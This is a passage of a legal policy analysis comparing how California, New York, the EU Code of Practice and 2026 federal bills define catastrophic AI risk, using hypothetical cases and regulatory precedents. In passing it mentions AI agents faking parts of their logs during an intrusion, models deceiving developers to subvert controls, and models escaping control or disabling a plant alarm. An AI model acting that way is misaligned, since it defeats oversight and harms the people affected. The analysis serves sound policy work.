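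"Limited" human intervention is also easier to show than the absence of any meaningful oversight. Someone who runs a fraud through an AI agent and checks on it once a week has probably intervened only to a limited extent, but under the enacted wording those checks might exclude the fraud from the definition.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations objected to both phrases that later disappeared. They called the definition "contradictory" because it listed a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct, and they said this was "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". The associations were right that the extra words brought in more harms, but listing alternatives is not contradictory.

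Their objection to "assist in a cyberattack" was stronger. They argued that existing software can already assist in one, and that criminals have long used computers and the internet for ransomware. Almost any model that can correct code could help a hacker a little, but the bill required a material contribution to very large losses, which would have excluded trivial help. Lawmakers removed the reference to assistance, although they could have kept it and set a higher standard, as SB 1047 did with "precise instructions".

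The associations named six things that a better definition would leave out. The September text gave them about half:

| The associations wanted to exclude | Result in September |
|---|---|
| Publicly available data | Excluded, if the information is available in a substantially similar form |
| Federal operations | Excluded, if lawful |
| Contributions that are not material | Excluded |
| Cyber threats | Excluded only when a human meaningfully supervises the attack |
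| Blackmail | Still covered, as extortion |
| Theft by deception | Still covered, as theft by false pretense |

In September, the privacy committee wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns" and listed the definitions and exemptions among the changes. It did not match each change to an objection, so although the associations got the changes shown in the table, their letter may not have been the cause. By then, they were publicly complaining about developer size, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties instead.

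The Chamber of Progress, another opponent, called evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk, but lawmakers kept it. The association also criticized the phrase "materially likely", which does not appear in the July definition.

Anthropic supported the September version. In its letter, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047, and conceded that no major legislation is perfect. It did not discuss the fact that the bill no longer covered assisted cyberattacks.

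The committee's argument about malware for unskilled attackers does not fit the enacted text because the committee first made it in July, when the bill still covered assistance, and repeated it almost word for word in September, after the bill had dropped that coverage.

Lawmakers narrowed incident reporting at the same time. The July text required a developer to report any loss of control that damaged property, and any deception a model used to subvert its developer's controls outside a test designed to elicit it. The developer did not have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The July text would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs.

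### New York's broader list of crimes

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered far more crimes than California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to result from either a CBRN weapon or a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

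Under this wording, recklessness was enough, so a developer would not have to decide whether the model that disabled the chemical plant's alarm had done the equivalent of murder or manslaughter. The death toll would still matter, because the leak killed 60 people, too few to meet the threshold in New York's first version but enough to meet the current one.

New York's text also had no single-incident rule, so deaths in different places could count together. In two other ways it was narrower than the current law. It did not treat evasion of control as a separate route to critical harm, so an escaped model counted only if it went on to commit a crime or help with a weapon. And if a human inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to meet three conditions:

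1. They were a substantial factor in causing the harm.
2. The human's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them.
3. A different design, better security or other safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Suppose a model gave a terrorist decisive help with a pathogen, and no reasonable safeguard could have prevented it. Under the third condition, the developer could have argued that the resulting deaths were not a critical harm. This makes sense as a rule about blame, but it is a poor rule for deciding which dangers to assess, since a danger without a known safeguard deserves particular attention.

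The 2026 amendment replaced the whole definition with California's. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she presented it as building on California's law and giving the leading technology states a common standard. That is a reason to match California's definition however good New York's own wording was, but it does not explain why recklessness or gross negligence should be irrelevant.

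### The Code's list, from six risks to four

Three drafts of the Code preceded the final text. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) appeared in November 2024, the same chairs' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December, and the third draft in March 2025.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
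|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN and cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, together with persuasion and misinformation | Compulsory if large-scale and harmful | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Not a separate risk | Not a separate risk |
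| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory, except for intentional misuse | For consideration | Left to the signatory's search |
| Other risks to fundamental rights | Optional | For consideration | For consideration | Left to the signatory's search |

The chairs explained in the second draft why they had changed how it treated automated AI research. They wrote that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but that signatories should consider them when they analyse risks. A model's ability to do AI research is a capability, and the harm might come later, if humans lost control of the models it helped to build. The second draft therefore listed automated research both as a capability and as an example of how oversight could fail, and signatories still had to study it.

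The second draft kept discrimination on the compulsory list but limited it to harm from a model's own tendencies, such as a widely used hiring model that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. It did not cover people deliberately using a model to discriminate. The third draft removed discrimination from the list.

The second draft's criteria for choosing risks suggest why. A risk had to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination fits this badly because older models are biased too. The chairs also considered practical questions:

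- whether major international frameworks recognised the risk
- whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it
- whether a company or researcher had already shown how to assess some part of it

These practical criteria favour risks that developers already study, which helps to explain why no draft made it compulsory to assess the trading crash, the dosing error or the blackout. A provider can hardly assess a market-wide crash on its own, for example. Discrimination meets the practical criteria much better, since researchers have tested models for bias for years. The required link to advanced capabilities is therefore the more likely reason it was removed.

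In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission. They argued that a code of practice could not narrow what legislators had agreed, and that providers should not be free to choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports their first argument because it expressly mentions fundamental rights. But the same definition requires a link to high-impact capabilities, so the code's drafters could reply that they were applying the Act.

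The final text partly addresses the second point by requiring signatories to look for other risks. The first draft made this optional (signatories "may" identify further risks), so a company could have stopped after assessing the six compulsory risks.

Other changes made it less likely that a signatory would find or closely examine an unlisted risk. The first draft called for "significant amounts" of exploratory testing, including open-ended red teaming by qualified outsiders, in which signatories would "strive to identify new risks". The final text requires open-ended testing only for risks a signatory has already identified. The second draft required risk tiers, including an unacceptable one, for every systemic risk a signatory identified, not only those on the compulsory list.

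The description of manipulation also became narrower. The first draft's version included large-scale persuasion, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". It did not require a strategy, so the chatbot whose unplanned bias shifts 500,000 votes would have fitted it more easily than it fits the final version.

In a note to the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines instead, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider. The list stayed in the Code, although guidelines would also have applied to providers that did not sign it, such as Meta.

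### The seven excluded cases under the old wording

The table applies the earlier state definitions to the seven cases that fail today. For SB 53, it uses the text of 8 July 2025.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Cyberattack that a gang directs, $3 billion | Inside | Inside ("assist") | Outside |
| 4. Conventional bombing, 80 dead | Probably inside (catch-all) | Outside | Outside |
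| 5. Dosing error, 600 dead | Probably inside (catch-all) | Outside | Possibly inside |
| 6. Trading crash, $200 billion in share value | Doubtful | Outside | Outside |
| 7. Persuasion sways an election | Doubtful | Outside | Outside |
| 9. Supervised model blacks out a grid, 70 dead | Probably inside (catch-all) | Outside | Outside |
| 10. Small group seizes a government | Probably inside if people die (catch-all) | Possibly inside | Outside |
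| **Clearly or probably inside** | **5** | **1** | **0** |

Without its catch-all clause, SB 1047 would have covered only the gang's cyberattack, and only if the target were critical infrastructure. Even with the clause, the bill would not have covered the bombing if the model had given the group only information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which it excluded. The two doubtful cases, the market crash and the manipulated election, cause no deaths, and a court might not have regarded them as harms to public safety and security.

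The July version of SB 53 might have covered the coup as well as the cyberattack. If the plotters used a model to help shut down the capital's communications and their soldiers then killed 500 people, the deaths would arise from a single scheme that involved assistance with a cyberattack. The bill would cover those deaths only if it kept both phrases that the trade associations opposed, and only with evidence that the model materially contributed to the deaths.

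Under New York's first version, the dosing error is the only one of the seven that might qualify. It would do so only if the hospitals had let the model set doses without meaningful human intervention and the mistake would have been gross negligence had a pharmacist made it. An ordinary miscalculation would not be enough. Without the single-incident rule, the 600 deaths could be counted together, but the model's conduct might still not meet this standard.

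Some of the old wording would also have excluded a case that the states cover now. The 60 deaths in case 11 are below the threshold of 100 in both the July version of SB 53 and New York's first version. Across all eleven cases, the clear and probable results are:

| Definition | Cases covered |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 9 |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | 4 |
| SB 53 with the amendments of 16 July | 5 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 3 |
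| Both state laws now | 4 |

By this count, New York's bill covered one more case after it adopted California's definition, even though it dropped a much longer list of crimes. Between July and September, California's bill stopped covering one case, a cyberattack directed by a gang.

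## Choosing between a closed list, a general duty and a mixture

SB 1047 would have covered more of the eleven cases than either current state law, but a law should also be judged by how much assessment work it requires and whether developers can tell what they have to do. A drafter can choose a closed list, a general duty to look for any serious harm, or a mixture like the EU Code, which specifies four risks and also requires an open search for others. Soder and Prović (2025) write in *From Code to Compliance* that specific rules can be obsolete before anyone applies them, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply.

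### The case for a closed list

The most familiar argument for a closed list is fair notice. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Jay Obernolte as saying that the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, will give developers "clear rules of the road". The bill's fines reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company has good reason to want to know in advance which harms it must examine. Carey thinks the EU's open category gives companies too little guidance. In finance, "systemic risk" refers to failures that economists have documented, such as the 2008 crisis, but the AI Act applies the term to harms that are still largely speculative.

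Fair notice matters most when a law punishes a company for failing to predict a harm, but a law can instead punish it for failing to look for harms. A developer can easily tell whether it has held a review, asked hospitals and power companies what worries them, and written down its reasons, even though nobody can be sure that a list of possible harms is complete. Closed lists are also less certain than they appear. California's leaves open what counts as a single incident, how much supervision is "meaningful" and when a model "evades" control.

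A closed list is also easier to enforce. An attorney general can prove that a developer skipped a test for a named risk much more easily than that it should have considered the risk of a trading crash. Chair AI Regulation gives an example of how a company could exploit open wording by admitting that a risk is significant but denying that it is "systemic". Better drafting can weaken that defence but probably cannot remove it. This is a good reason to name the worst risks even in a law that also has a general duty, but it does not justify relying on a list alone.

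Anthropic defends a short list as a way to set priorities. Its policy framework would have developers test for "a defined set of catastrophic risks": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Anthropic chose these because it considers the harms severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Good tests are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, warns that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that do not exist yet. A longer list could take people away from unfinished work on pathogens.

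However, a general duty need not treat every harm alike. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a full assessment takes 200 working days and a first look takes one. Four full assessments would take 800 days, and a first look at 50 other harms would add 50 days, or about 6%. Any harm that looked serious would then need a full assessment, but the search itself can be quick. Many unlisted harms also need different experts, which reduces competition for staff time. For example, a pharmacist would study dosing errors, not the virologist who tests whether models help with pathogens. The developer's engineers would still have to support both projects.

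Narrow laws are also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most ambitious ones failed. A closed list that becomes law protects more people than a catch-all clause in a vetoed bill. But SB 1047, which was vetoed, also imposed heavier safety duties than its successors, and few critics objected specifically to its catch-all. Its veto is therefore weak evidence that covering a broad range of harms makes a bill unpassable.

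### The case for a general duty

A list reflects what its drafters feared when they wrote it. Carey quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote that nuclear power systems had not had enough time to "express themselves", and suggests the same is true of AI. Even lists from the same period differ. Anthropic's four categories include automated research but not manipulation, while the Code includes manipulation and treats automated research as one route to loss of control. The state definition names neither. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that automated research could amplify the other three risks. If informed people cannot agree on four categories, any closed list will probably omit something that some of them consider serious.

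A closed list can also give a developer a reason not to investigate harms that are not on it. Suppose an employee suspects that a model miscalculates drug doses. The state laws do not require the company to investigate, and if it does, a patient's family could use the findings against it in court. Under a general duty, the failure to investigate would itself be a breach. The members of the European Parliament who protested about the Code's third draft were similarly concerned about leaving the choice to providers.

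A badly designed general duty has the same weakness. Under the Code, a signatory has to do a lot of work on a risk it identifies but almost none on one it dismisses early, so it has the least work to do if its search finds no risks.

This supports the criticism that open duties lead to perfunctory assessments. It is also consistent with the public record, in which Anthropic and OpenAI have added no risks to the Code's four, although outsiders cannot tell whether the companies searched carefully for others.

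Closed lists do not prevent perfunctory work either, since a developer can satisfy the state laws with a multiple-choice biology quiz. Both approaches need someone to check the quality of the work. Even a thin review leaves a record that officials can question. The main danger is false comfort, because after a disaster a company might present two paragraphs as proof that it had been careful. A statute could reduce that danger by providing that an inadequate review is no defence.

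### Chemicals that were not on the lists

US rules for chemical plants show how a list can miss hazards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each require companies to manage listed dangerous chemicals carefully. But some accidents come from reactions in which a chemical decomposes or combines with another, and the temperature climbs faster and faster until the vessel bursts. In 1998 such an accident injured nine workers at a Morton International plant in New Jersey. It prompted a wider investigation by the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that studies accidents but cannot write rules.

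The investigation led to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002). According to the Board's *Status Change Summary*, it found 167 serious incidents between 1980 and 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither agency's rule covered.

OSHA listed some chemicals that can react on their own, but, as EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* explains, a list of single substances misses dangers that come from a combination of chemicals or from the conditions in a particular process. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that lists were "an inadequate approach" to these hazards, according to ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. Chemical Safety Board*. Some AI harms also arise from combinations. The attack on the water utility uses both persuasion and hacking, and the trading crash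 requires many agents in one market, so testing each ability or agent separately could miss both harms.

The "more than half" figure is weaker evidence against lists than it looks because it doesn't account for how many processes used listed chemicals and how many used unlisted ones. Suppose 10% of reactive processes used listed chemicals and accounted for half of the accidents. Their accident rate would be nine times that of the other processes, and the regulators would have chosen well what to list. Many of the accidents also happened before the rules existed. OSHA issued its standard in 1992, and companies did not have to comply with the EPA's until 1999. The study shows that the lists did not cover many serious accidents, but not that a broader rule would have prevented them.

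The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted OSHA to extend its standard and make companies evaluate the potential for hazardous reactions in each covered process, but it did not ask regulators to abandon lists. It also asked both agencies to collect more information about reactive accidents. An industry representative had argued at a public meeting that voluntary guidance and better training would work best, though EHS Today reports that he was willing to consider a performance-based programme.

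A year after the Board's vote, neither agency had decided whether to adopt the recommendations, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards* (2003). OSHA did more to make companies aware of the danger. The Board welcomed this, but its chair insisted that "a revision of the standard is necessary" (Oil & Gas Journal, *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals*). New Jersey extended its own rules to reactive hazards in 2003. OSHA had the power to act throughout, but was still consulting on the idea in 2022. A power to extend a list can therefore achieve little if nothing forces the regulator to decide.

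### The Clean Air Act's general duty

Since 1990, section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act has imposed a general duty that extends to unlisted chemicals. Anyone who handles a listed substance or "any other extremely hazardous substance", in any quantity, must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe plant, and limit the consequences if a release occurs. The clause follows a similar duty in workplace safety law, which courts apply to hazards that the employer or its industry recognises and could feasibly reduce.

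The clause did not stop accidents with unlisted chemicals. In 1999 an explosion at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania killed a member of the public and damaged nearby businesses. The EPA's rule did not cover hydroxylamine, the chemical involved, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Data* (2003). One accident cannot show that a general duty is useless, but the Board plainly thought the clause could not replace specific rules on reactions.

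A regulator can enforce a general duty, as the EPA does with this clause. A typical case involves a cold-storage warehouse with a few thousand pounds of ammonia, below the 10,000 pounds that would bring it under the detailed rule. Inspectors compare the warehouse with the refrigeration industry's safety standards, and the company pays a penalty and makes repairs. But the clause does not require operators to file anything, so the agency often learns of a problem only from an inspection or a leak. Enforcement is also easier in an industry with detailed standards than in one where nobody has agreed on what a careful company would do.

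An AI regulator would usually be in the harder position. It could judge an assessment of dosing errors partly against hospital pharmacy standards, but there is no accepted test for whether thousands of trading agents will all sell at once. However, the EPA oversees thousands of sites, while the Code's chairs expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 providers. An AI law could therefore require every provider to file its reasoning without overwhelming the regulator.

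### From a list of pathogens to broader criteria

US oversight of risky biological research has moved from a short list towards a mixture. Federal policies from 2012 and 2014 covered 15 agents and toxins, including anthrax and the Ebola virus, and seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making an agent resistant to treatment. A project needed special review only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed effect. The original SARS virus was not on the list, so these policies did not cover experiments to make it spread more easily. A separate framework in 2017 partly filled the gap by covering research likely to create an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential.

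In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined the two approaches. It greatly lengthened the list and, for the most dangerous research, added a test of whether scientists could reasonably anticipate creating a pathogen with pandemic potential, whichever pathogen they started with. The scientist makes the first assessment, the institution reviews it, and the funding agency can impose conditions or refuse to fund the work.

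On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy's effective date, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order defines this research by its possible results, such as a more transmissible disease, rather than by a list of agents. The White House missed the deadline in September 2025. Officials have to explain more when criteria are broad, and researchers have to wait for that explanation.

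The move towards criteria shows that officials who had used a list for a decade considered it too narrow, but it does not show that criteria prevent accidents. The government also funds much of this research and can withhold the money, which it cannot do to a privately financed AI company. The review inside each institution would be easier to copy. Someone assesses a borderline experiment before it begins, even if the reviewers then decide that it needs no further oversight.

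### Six clauses a drafter could add

A legislature could keep California's definition and extend it one clause at a time. The table gives sample wording for six clauses and shows which of the seven excluded cases each would cover. In the wording, "the office" means whichever agency oversees developers.

| Clause | Sample wording | Excluded cases it would reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all | A fourth kind of conduct: "acting, or failing to act, in any other way that materially contributes to the harm" | 2, 4 and 9, and 10 if more than 50 people die | Developers must search without a list |
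| Linked incidents | "'Single incident' includes events within 12 months that share a plan, a cause or a defect in the model" | None alone; 5 with the catch-all | Small risks to many users add up |
| Assisted cyberattacks | "conducting a cyberattack, or giving expert-level assistance to a person who conducts one" | 2 | Tests with skilled human attackers |
| Rejected risks | "The developer shall publish each large-scale harm it considered, including every harm on the office's list, and its reasons for assessing it or not" | Any on the office's list, but only for an explanation | Boilerplate, and fear of lawsuits |
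| Power to add risks | "The office may add a harm or a kind of conduct by regulation, and shall decide any petition to do so within 180 days" | Any the office adds | Delay, and possible political misuse |
| Assessor for the remainder | "The office shall assess, or appoint an independent evaluator to assess, any large-scale harm that no developer must assess" | All seven, if it has the staff | Public money and access to company data |

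The catch-all would make the first three kinds of conduct almost redundant, since it would cover nearly everything they cover. A developer would have to consider every foreseeable way its model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, which amounts to a general duty with a severity threshold. The words "in any other way" would also address a possible weakness of SB 1047's version by making it harder for a court to limit the clause to attacks and crimes.

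The clause still would not cover the trading crash or election manipulation without bloodshed, because neither meets the severity tests. To cover them, a drafter would have to add other measures of severity, such as a large fall in share values or interference with a national election.

**Counting linked incidents together** would settle the case of the escaped model that steals $600 million twice. It would also let the 600 deaths from the dosing error count as one total, though the law would still need the catch-all to cover them. But these models have so many users that even rare injuries can add up to a large total. If 500 million people use a chatbot and the same defect seriously injures one in five million of them, the total is 100 injuries. Combined with the catch-all, counting linked incidents together could therefore put many popular models above the threshold. A drafter could set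 a higher threshold for linked events. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" in California's July 2025 text would have caused less trouble, but it suits a criminal's plan better than a software defect.

**Covering assisted cyberattacks** raises a dual-use problem, because the same help can serve a gang or a company testing its own defences. The clause would require developers to assess that help but would not ban it. The expert-level standard would exclude trivial help. Developers that have signed the Code should already be testing for this risk, so the clause would add little to their costs.

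**The duty to publish rejected risks** resembles an option in METR's example framework. On its own, it would reward a company for considering as few risks as possible, so the sample wording also requires the company to respond to a list that the office keeps. A company could dismiss each entry in one sentence, but hospital pharmacists or market regulators could then challenge those answers. Publishing detailed reasons might sometimes help an attacker, but redaction rules like those in SB 53 could reduce that risk.

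**A power to add risks** could keep a list current if the agency uses it. OSHA's long delay is the reason for the 180-day limit on petitions. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed", but in its later policy proposals it warned against overly broad regulatory power. A legislature could respect both concerns by requiring published evidence and public consultation before any addition. Those safeguards would matter most for manipulation, since an administration could use that category to pressure a company whose chatbot criticised it.

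**An assessor for the remainder** is the best way to deal with harms that no developer can assess alone. If five companies' models run the trading agents, someone has to obtain data from all five. The Chemical Safety Board did similar work for chemical plants when it studied accidents at many companies and found a gap that no single company had to look for. The study took two years, partly because there was no comprehensive source of information on such accidents.

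An office with only a few staff could not do this for every possible harm, so it would have to choose. New York already charges large developers for a share of its office's costs, and a similar levy could pay for the work. Developers might also treat every unlisted harm as the government's responsibility, so the clause would work better alongside a duty on developers to search for such harms than in place of one.

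### Scope clauses in the bills of 2026

The main federal proposals keep a closed list. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, defined catastrophic risk largely as the states do but did not require the harm to arise from a "single incident". That change alone would not change the result in any of the eleven cases. The draft also called for yearly recommendations on whether to update key definitions.

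The same representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) followed in July and restored the single-incident rule. Its definition is otherwise close to California's, with several important differences.

| | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Help that "is not publicly available" with a CBRN or cyber weapon |
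| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months |
| Loss of control as a reportable incident | Only if it causes death or injury | Reportable without any injury |
| Agency's role in changing the scope | Can recommend changes, but California's review covers only developers and models | Can raise the compute and financial thresholds |

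The bill's reference to cyber weapons would probably cover the gang's cyberattack, so the bill would cover five of the eleven cases. However, the bill does not define "cyber weapon". Custom malware presumably counts, but a gang that used a model only to guess passwords might argue that it never built or released a weapon.

The phrase "not publicly available" could create a new gap. A developer might claim that its model's help with a pathogen is publicly available because a rival's chatbot offers the same help. That argument would fail under the bill's separate exclusion for public information, which requires a source other than a foundation model. A court should probably read the two provisions together and reject the claim, but adding the same requirement to the weapons clause would remove the doubt.

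The bill's developer test would narrow a gap in the state laws, because the company with a 10^26 model and $400 million in yearly revenue would have to write a framework if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. However, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary could also set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. This could improve the assessment of listed harms, but the Under Secretary could not add harms to the list.

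For the largest developers, the bill would also require licensed outside verifiers to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is much stricter than any in the state laws, but a verifier would have no duty to consider the blackout or the dosing error, because neither fits the definition of catastrophic risk.

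Anthropic's federal draft, which Politico published in October, appears to have a narrower list of risks for its strongest power, which is to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could use this power only over a foreseeable and imminent risk that meets California's thresholds and comes from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. On that description, the government could not block a model for helping to build a nuclear weapon unless one of those three grounds also applied.

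Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits Anthropic's draft bill with useful provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But he criticises it as rigid because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law.

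Cimino also said that the thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agrees with critics who find them too high and cites the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. Lower thresholds would cover smaller attacks and escapes, but no new kinds of conduct. Even if a single death were enough to meet the threshold, the dosing error would still fall outside California's definition.

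Illinois House Bill 4705 also begins its definition of catastrophic risk as California's law does, although its findings state that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The duty of care in the US Senate's draft is closer to a general duty. It could cover unlisted harms, but it might mainly help victims sue afterwards unless the final text also required assessments in advance.

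The federal wording matters more because these bills would restrict what states can add. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI. California could therefore set rules for hospitals that use a model to set drug doses, but it might not be able to widen its definition of catastrophic risk to make the model's developer assess dosing errors.
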